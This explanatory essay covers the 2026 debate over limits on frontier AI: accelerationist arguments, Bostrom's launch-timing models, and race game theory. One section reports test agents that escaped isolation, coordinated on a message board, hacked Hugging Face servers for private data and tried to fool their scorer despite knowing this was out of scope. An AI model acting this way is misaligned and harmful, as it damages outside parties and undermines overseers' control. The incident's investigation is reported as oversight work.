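# How AI developers and accelerationists argue about limits on frontier AI, and whether their commitments change what they do

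## Who is arguing and what could be limited

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A handful of companies train these models, and during 2026 the heads of several said publicly that the work may need limits. Accelerationists, who include investors, online writers and government officials, believe that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that most limits do more harm than good. The dispute is about both the limits and whether the companies asking for them are sincere.

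The main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok). Chinese companies follow closely. In July 2026 one of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download. It reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

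Kimi K3 has open weights, meaning that its developer has published them. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model. Publishing them keeps the technology from belonging to a few firms and gives people who defend against cyberattacks more tools, but a developer cannot monitor or recall a model that others run on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models.

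Two worries lie behind most calls for limits. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each generation might build the next one faster than people could. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Writing code is only part of research, and people still direct the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless thinks that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives it as his first reason for slowing down.

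The other worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. A misaligned model can do limited damage if it only answers questions, but one that designs its successors might pass its faults on to them, with fewer people in a position to notice.

### The two camps and where they overlap

The accelerationists take their name from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as BasedBeffJezos. Its followers treat faster technological growth as good in itself and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out a similar outlook in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

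In Washington, the best-known voice on this side is David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar. While still in that post, he warned that too much pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). When Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard, he called the result concerning and used it to argue for light regulation (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). Fortune (2026) reported that he also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules so that the burden falls more on competitors than on themselves.

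The developers who ask for limits are also speeding AI up, because they are racing each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, took this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, and leading others to race too. He considers Anthropic's idea of good practice badly inadequate, so he thinks its influence on rivals does not justify the acceleration.

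Product launches also continued. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, within a month of Amodei's call to slow down, and OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 interface worldwide on 7 October, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Launches like these show that commercial competition had not let up, but they do not break a promise to slow the growth of capabilities. Haiku 5.5's selling point, for instance, was that it cost about 75 percent less to run than its predecessor.

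OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, openly takes a position between the two sides. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more". In a separate policy statement, OpenAI argued that AI at around today's level should face minimal extra regulation, a position most accelerationists could accept. Meta's leaders disagree publicly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects the case for slowing AI development, as Semafor reported, while its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a petition for the tools to slow it.

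Accelerationists do not reject every limit. Sacks told the developers that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. In remarks collected by The Indian Express, he objects to their asking for a regulatory framework first. Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, would speed up protective and decentralising technologies ahead of others. The Trump administration, despite its talk of deregulation, held back models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Nolan described.

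Some critics of the developers belong to neither camp. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large laboratories' plan to coordinate on safety a cartel by another name. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, wanted more openness and asked to join Anthropic's programme for outside evaluators.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the models as AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on a computer, and gave each agent a program to break into. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and intended each to work in isolation. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198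 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

Stuck agents got past the controls, exchanged messages and reached the internet. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked it to the intrusion the next day and admitted its part on 21 July. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant.

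OpenAI then let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate on its premises for six days, unpaid. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the attack's height, over 90 percent quickly joined in. These agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they expected it to help their peers.

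Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early press accounts had described a theft of test answers. The scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, and the effort earned them no extra points. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out a later break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators stated that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

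Warnings about AI that escapes control had circulated for years without moving many people. Jasmine Sun, a journalist speaking on the podcast ChinaTalk, thought that editors had dismissed them as speculation or as behaviour from artificial test environments, and that a break-in at a real company, Hugging Face, with no human attacker behind it, changed their minds. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the same programme, was less impressed. He argued that a thousand copies of a persistent model will hack if they are stripped of safeguards and told to, and that the step from there to human extinction remains very big. His argument explains the hacking better than the choice of target, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

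The incident also alarmed people who run AI companies. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Amodei gave it as his second reason for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. That forecast rests on his own judgement of how fast capabilities are growing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

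### From the 2023 pause letter to November 2026

The demand to slow down is older than the incident. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, with a government moratorium if the developers would not agree. During the pause, developers were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including Musk's.

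The pause did not happen, as MIT Technology Review (2023) noted six months later. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause.

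The main steps since then:

- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement collects more than 134,000 signatures.
- 14 July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body, which industry would fund and the federal government oversee, to test models before release.
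- 24 July: Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallies Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic does not sign, though it replies that it has never sought a ban on them, as Willison (2026) recorded.
- 28 July: *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by employees of the leading developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people sign within about a day.
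- 12 September: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted. That night Sacks dares OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.
- Late September: developers and the White House agree on a voluntary accord.
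- 30 November: Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law, while still rejecting a stop or a pause. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publish OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The main change over these three and a half years was in who was asking for limits. In 2023 the pressure came from outside the leading laboratories, but by late 2026 their own chief executives were drafting proposals. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the remaining obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

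### Four things to limit and three parties to do it

People who agree that AI "needs limits" may have quite different measures in mind. A limit can apply to training, which produces a model; to internal use, where the developer runs the model within the company, often to do more AI research; to release to customers or the public; or to permitted uses, meaning what customers may use the model for. One company can impose the limit on itself, several companies can agree on it, or the state can require it. The table gives an example of each combination. Some of these limits were put in place, and others are only proposals.

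| Object of the limit | One company | Companies together | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 | The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to pause for six months | Amodei would let regulators block training that lacks adequate safeguards |
| Internal use | Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next one | Amodei wants developers in democracies to agree on limits to unchecked progress | Amodei would write a wait of 60 to 90 days into law |
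| Release | OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users | Musk suggested that rivals review each other's models before release | US officials held back Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Permitted uses | Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Google and OpenAI staff urged resistance to military pressure for looser rules | Amodei suggests an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons |

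A limit in one row can miss a danger in another. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do little to enforce limits on how people use them.

The three parties do not always want the same limits, and in one case the state opposed a limit that a company had set for itself. After Anthropic refused the two military and surveillance uses, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

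Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would be a state-imposed limit on internal use. A developer that had trained a markedly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the new model before it helps to build another. It would not in itself stop the developer from selling the model in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day trial restricts the same activity, though the company remains free to use models it has cleared for safety and security research. The trial binds only Anthropic, which can drop it at will.

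OpenAI's statement of the same day is harder to classify. Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, or stated levels of ability, which would restrict further development. They want all laboratories to meet the same standards, but do not say whether companies would enforce them by agreement or a government would enforce them by law.

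## The accelerationist case against slowing AI

Accelerationists oppose a slowdown for several separate reasons. Some of their arguments assume that growth is good in itself. Others assume only that people want to live longer and stay free, which makes them harder for supporters of slowing to dismiss.

### The argument from physics

One of the founding texts of e/acc is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Verdon. He starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of the energy and gives it off as heat. From this Verdon builds a case for speeding up technology:

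1. Futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do further work) are far more probable than others.
2. Life captures energy better than dead matter does, intelligent life does it better still, and market economies, which Verdon regards as a form of intelligence, do it on the largest scale.
3. Bigger and smarter civilisations are therefore what nature tends to produce.
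4. People should go along with this tendency, which Verdon calls the "will of the universe".
5. People should therefore speed up technology, including AI.

England's work supports a narrower claim than the opening premise. The theorems behind it compare how likely a change is with how likely the same change is to run backwards. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. The theorems do not rank all possible futures by energy use, because the outcome also depends on where a system starts and how fast each process can run. Using up energy also does not require intelligence, since the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

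The argument would fail even with better physics, because a physical tendency does not show that something is good. Philosophers since David Hume have called this the gap between "is" and "ought". A reader commenting under Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, explaining that the will of the universe is for her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor could be right about the nutrients, but that would not be a reason to let her die. Verdon's notes also count states among the large organisms that nature has produced, so a state that restricts AI would seem to be as natural as a company that builds it.

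Verdon also has a more practical argument, which does not assume that growth is good because it is natural. Most usable energy lies beyond the Earth, and he thinks trying to keep humanity as it is would end in catastrophic failure. If he is right, anyone who wants intelligence to last has a reason to want growth. But to accept this argument, people would have to care more about intelligence in general than about human beings. Verdon writes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and he expects consciousness to move to other materials. On this view, AI systems replacing humanity could count as a success, provided they were conscious. He thinks evolution would put unconscious systems at a disadvantage, but he offers no evidence.

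The practical argument also gives little reason to hurry. A ten-year delay is trivial compared with the time a civilisation would need to spread through space, whereas extinction would stop it from spreading at all.

### Counting delay as deaths

Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed at all, and he called the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. In a passage that TechRadar quoted, he listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

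The argument has three premises: AI will prevent many deaths, slowing AI will postpone this, and causing deaths by postponement is morally like killing. The third premise implies that legislators who cut a medical research budget are morally like murderers, which few people believe. But the argument doesn't depend on calling delay murder. If people die because a cure came late, their deaths are still a harm caused by the delay.

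A second Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Most proposals to slow AI target the training of frontier models, and hospitals could keep using the models they have. But medical researchers also use general models, so slowing frontier development could delay some cures. The article also asked about the people AI might kill. If those deaths count too, Andreessen's argument depends on whether slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevents.

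Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. On average, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.2 billion, which is about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in roughly 1,400. With a larger reduction, it would save more lives than it lost.

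Each row below changes one assumption in that starting case.

| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.07 |
| AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year | 0.01 |
| AI would prevent every death, about 62 million a year | 0.76 |
| The delay lasts five years | 0.37 |
| Only a tenth of the benefit depends on the models that slow down | 0.007 |
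| Each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.02 |
| Extinction also prevents the lives of 80 billion future people | 0.007 |

Much of the disagreement about deaths from delay is really about how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent could justify a year's delay if it removed even a hundredth of that risk. But if the risk is 0.05 percent, the delay in the starting case would not be justified even if it removed the risk entirely.

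A delay also might not reduce the risk. If Chinese developers carried on, or if companies spent the extra year on products instead of safety, people would die because of the delay without anyone being safer. New drugs take years to pass clinical trials, but if every later step also comes a year late, the delay causes just as many deaths, only later.

### Models of the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzes the harm from delay in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or the 62 million a year in the table above.

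His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

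The 97 percent figure is high partly because the model is based only on average life expectancy. By the same rule, killing 97 people in every 100 for certain would be worthwhile if the other three then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year of an already long life. This makes waiting more attractive, but he finds that it does not radically change the results.

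Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. His formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to deaths that year.

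One of Bostrom's inputs, a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, overstates the harm of waiting. It gives the right average lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because many people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. The table applies Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 20 percent, first with his death rate and then, as an illustration, with the actual rate of about 0.76 percent a year.

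| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay at a 2.5 percent death rate | Best delay at a 0.76 percent death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 11 years |
| 25 percent | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longer delays in the right-hand column are somewhat too long, because people now alive would age and die at a rising rate while they waited. Even so, the correction matters a great deal when safety improves at a moderate pace. Both columns show a pattern Bostrom points out. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done.

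The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. It moves later if people care less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life are then worth less to them, and earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people also favours speed, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

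In his more elaborate models, safety progress is uneven. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then delay full deployment for some months or a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption that safety work is most productive soon after the system exists, and on treating the system as safe to study during the pause. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a pause that begins once the system exists might come too late.

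When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he stressed that he had left out the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. His survey of earlier models, most of which take that perspective, shows how much it matters. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

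A 2021 model by D. Binder weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival, but doesn't count ordinary deaths. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of success by more than the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the best delay could be far longer than in Bostrom's 2026 model, where 2.5 percent of people die each year.

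The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value fast, people should stop early, because they would soon be risking their lives for luxuries. But Jones finds that a much larger risk is worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. The accelerationist case is therefore stronger when it rests on medicine than on economic growth alone.

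One model in the survey supports acceleration even for people whose main concern is extinction. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a dangerous period when it is advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period and raise the odds of long-run survival, even if it increased the danger at first. The argument holds only if richer societies do spend more on safety.

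### Central control as the greater danger

Many accelerationists are more afraid of whoever would control AI than of AI itself. They reason that slowing AI everywhere would require an authority that could monitor the world's computing centres and shut them down. Whoever held that power could abuse it, and AI would help them keep it. If such a lasting abuse of power is worse or more likely than a disaster caused by AI, slowing AI is riskier than letting it continue.

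In his notes, Verdon also gives reasons to expect such an authority to fail. He says regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top affects everything below. He thinks even total surveillance would not help, because no model that people can understand would capture a whole civilisation. Andreessen similarly argues that the people who run centralised systems do not look out for individuals because they do not have to, whereas markets can lift people out of poverty.

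Verdon cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to argue for competition. In his wording, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. On this argument, regulation makes companies more alike, so they adapt more slowly. The comparison works when a company's failure harms mainly that company, since others can learn from it and carry on, but not when a failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn. Fisher's theorem may be a good reason to allow many different AI products, but it does not justify taking an irreversible risk even once.

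One can fear central control without accepting e/acc's philosophy. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could also move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.

The seriousness of the danger depends on who slows development. A developer with a lead over its rivals could use the extra time to take precautions. This would require no inspectors or new laws, and the slowdown would end when a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, though he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium carries more of the risks that accelerationists fear, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent because nobody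 could continue the work. The argument is therefore much stronger against a global ban than against a company delaying its own next model.

Racing could concentrate power too, since the winner might control a technology that nobody else could match. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz conceded that keeping AI under human control means letting some group of people choose part of the world's course, and that there are reasons to worry about this, but concluded that people should work out the best way to do it. He also noticed that opponents of the AI employees' petition expected progress that was very fast by historical standards but much slower than what he had in mind. This explains much of the disagreement, because people who expect AI to remain powerful but manageable will see a new authority as the main threat, while those who expect superintelligence soon will worry that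 without one, no human will be in charge.

### Where Buterin accepts slowing

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the fear of central control but draws a different conclusion. He introduced d/acc in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". People on opposite sides shared the essay approvingly, including Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about it.

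The "d" in d/acc stands for several words, chiefly defensive, decentralised and democratic. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his review of the idea's first year, Buterin (2025) wrote that he wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers. He also prefers technologies that spread power to ones that let a small elite decide for everyone. His idea of defence is more like democratic Switzerland than feudal lords in their castles. As signs of progress, he listed open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts.

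Cleaner air protects against a pandemic without giving anyone a new weapon, so almost nobody objects to this part of the programme. But installing air filters in the world's buildings would take years, whereas anyone can copy an AI model in hours. If attackers benefit from AI before the defences are ready, a supporter of d/acc has a reason to slow AI down.

Buterin accepts this. In the same review, he suggested that if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak, there should be a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would keep running only with weekly approval from several international bodies. He would exempt consumer hardware, which limits the threat to ordinary users, but the plan would still give a few institutions enormous power for a time.

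In March 2026 Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, hosted by a16z crypto, which is part of Andreessen's investment firm. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he was not against artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. On the figures used earlier, those four extra years would mean 24 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, or by 3 points if AGI could prevent every death.

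Buterin was concerned about more than extinction. Coinlive reported that he named two main risks, that powerful AI falls into the wrong hands and that it makes authoritarian rule permanent. The second worried him more. Even the strongest past regimes had weaknesses and left people ways to escape, and he feared that AI would remove both. So for Buterin the danger of central control is itself a reason to be careful with AI.

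Verdon, who now runs the company Extropic, defended developing AI as quickly as possible. The programme covered thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for more than 20 minutes before reaching the core disagreement, so the physics in his 2022 notes evidently remained central to the e/acc case.

### Whether predictions of doom help to cause it

Another accelerationist argument is that people who predict an AI catastrophe make one more likely. Followers of e/acc call this hyperstition, a term for a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. The term comes from the circle around Nick Land, the philosopher whom Verdon's notes credit with founding accelerationism. The argument holds only if predictions change what people or AI systems do in ways that add to the danger. On this argument, people who warn about AI should stop, or at least speak differently.

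Fear of AI has probably already helped speed up its development. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead, and the founders of Anthropic later left OpenAI in part over safety. Both companies then made the race more competitive. Bostrom adds that a campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify competition between countries. It could also radicalise some people or, if no disaster followed, discredit those who had warned of one.

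A more direct route is also possible through training data. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that turn on people, and a model might learn to play that part. The Hugging Face incident does not look like an example, given the motives the outside investigators found. If such stories did cause bad behaviour, developers could change the training data, which would not require anyone to speed up.

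Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research or lead the world to prepare more seriously. The hyperstition argument is therefore a reason to think about how to phrase a warning and whom to give it to, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. If AI is dangerous for technical reasons, keeping quiet would not make it safer.

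### An accelerationist argument for pacing

Some accelerationists think that a slower pace would lead to advanced AI sooner. Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends this view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, whose subtitle is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He adapted it from a saying popular among American soldiers, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast", which means that people who rush make mistakes and lose more time correcting them than they saved by rushing.

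Rao first published the essay in his newsletter on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, and the technology publisher O'Reilly ran it nine days later. Rao did not side with the safety movement. On 17 September he mocked effective altruism (EA), a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety research, in a piece subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

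An accelerationist can support pacing without valuing safety for its own sake. Suppose a serious AI accident would lead governments to freeze development for ten years. A six-month slowdown would then bring advanced AI sooner on average if it lowered the probability of such an accident by more than five percentage points. If the freeze would last only two years, the slowdown would have to lower that probability by more than 25 points.

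An accident might not lead to a freeze. The Hugging Face attack did not, though one that killed people might provoke a much harsher response. Accelerationists can also object that a slowdown might last too long. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, for instance because the people in charge find a reason to postpone the launch each time its date arrives. An accelerationist who agrees to pacing would therefore want it to end automatically unless somebody makes a new case for continuing.

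## The argument that no developer can slow down alone

A company can want AI development to slow down and still carry on at full speed. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. Each leading company would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race.
2. A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence to the others.
3. It gains little safety in return, because the others go on building the systems it was worried about.
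4. Each company therefore continues, whatever it expects the others to do.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Anthropic had already made the third point in June 2026, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The company argued that a pause by one developer would mostly change who was in front, and said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

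### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A company that slows down adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a serious accident, and a company that races adds 20. If an accident happens, both companies lose 100 points, whoever caused it, because customers leave and governments step in. These numbers are invented to show how the argument works. In each cell, A's expected payoff comes first.

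| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 40, 40 | −5, 55 |
| A races | 55, −5 | 10, 10 |

If B slows, A gets 55 by racing and 40 by slowing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and loses 5 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 10 each, although each would get 40 if both slowed.

A company that races gains 30 points in sales and loses 15 to added risk. The other company loses 45 points, which the racing company has no reason to count. Several things could change the decision to race.

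| Change to the starting case | Sales gained by racing | Cost of the added risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | Race |
| The company has a large lead, so racing gains it little | 10 | 15 | Slow |
| It owes another 120 points in damages if its own models cause the accident | 30 | 33 | Slow |
| An accident costs it 250 points | 30 | 37.5 | Slow |
| An accident costs it 250 points, but it thinks its own racing adds only 5 points of risk | 30 | 12.5 | Race |

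The last two rows matter for developers who say that AI could kill everyone. If a company would lose more than 200 points in an accident, slowing down is the better choice even if the rival races, so the simple dilemma no longer explains why such a company continues. Overconfidence might explain it. Felstead notes that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should be the one to keep going.

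Liability for damages appeals to people who dislike regulation, including Sacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product does even if the company was not careless. But no company can pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Amodei wants safety regulation in addition to existing liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

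Verification does not change any number in the table. It allows each company to promise that it will slow down for as long as the other does, which is useful only if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs recur every quarter. A company that secretly races gets 55 instead of 40 until its rival finds out, and 10 from then on, because the rival races too. If q is the chance that the competition is still going when the rival finds out, keeping the promise pays at least as well when

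40 ≥ 55(1 − q) + 10q

So q must be at least one third. If the competition has a 90 percent chance of lasting from each quarter to the next, inspectors could take up to ten quarters to discover the cheating and still deter it. If the chance is 50 percent, they would have only one quarter. Recursive self-improvement therefore makes agreements harder to keep, since a company that expects to win soon has little to fear from retaliation later.

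### More competitors and more information

The real race has more than two companies, and they know something about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both complications, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

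The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team also has a 1/n chance of having won anyway, in which case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance:

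se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

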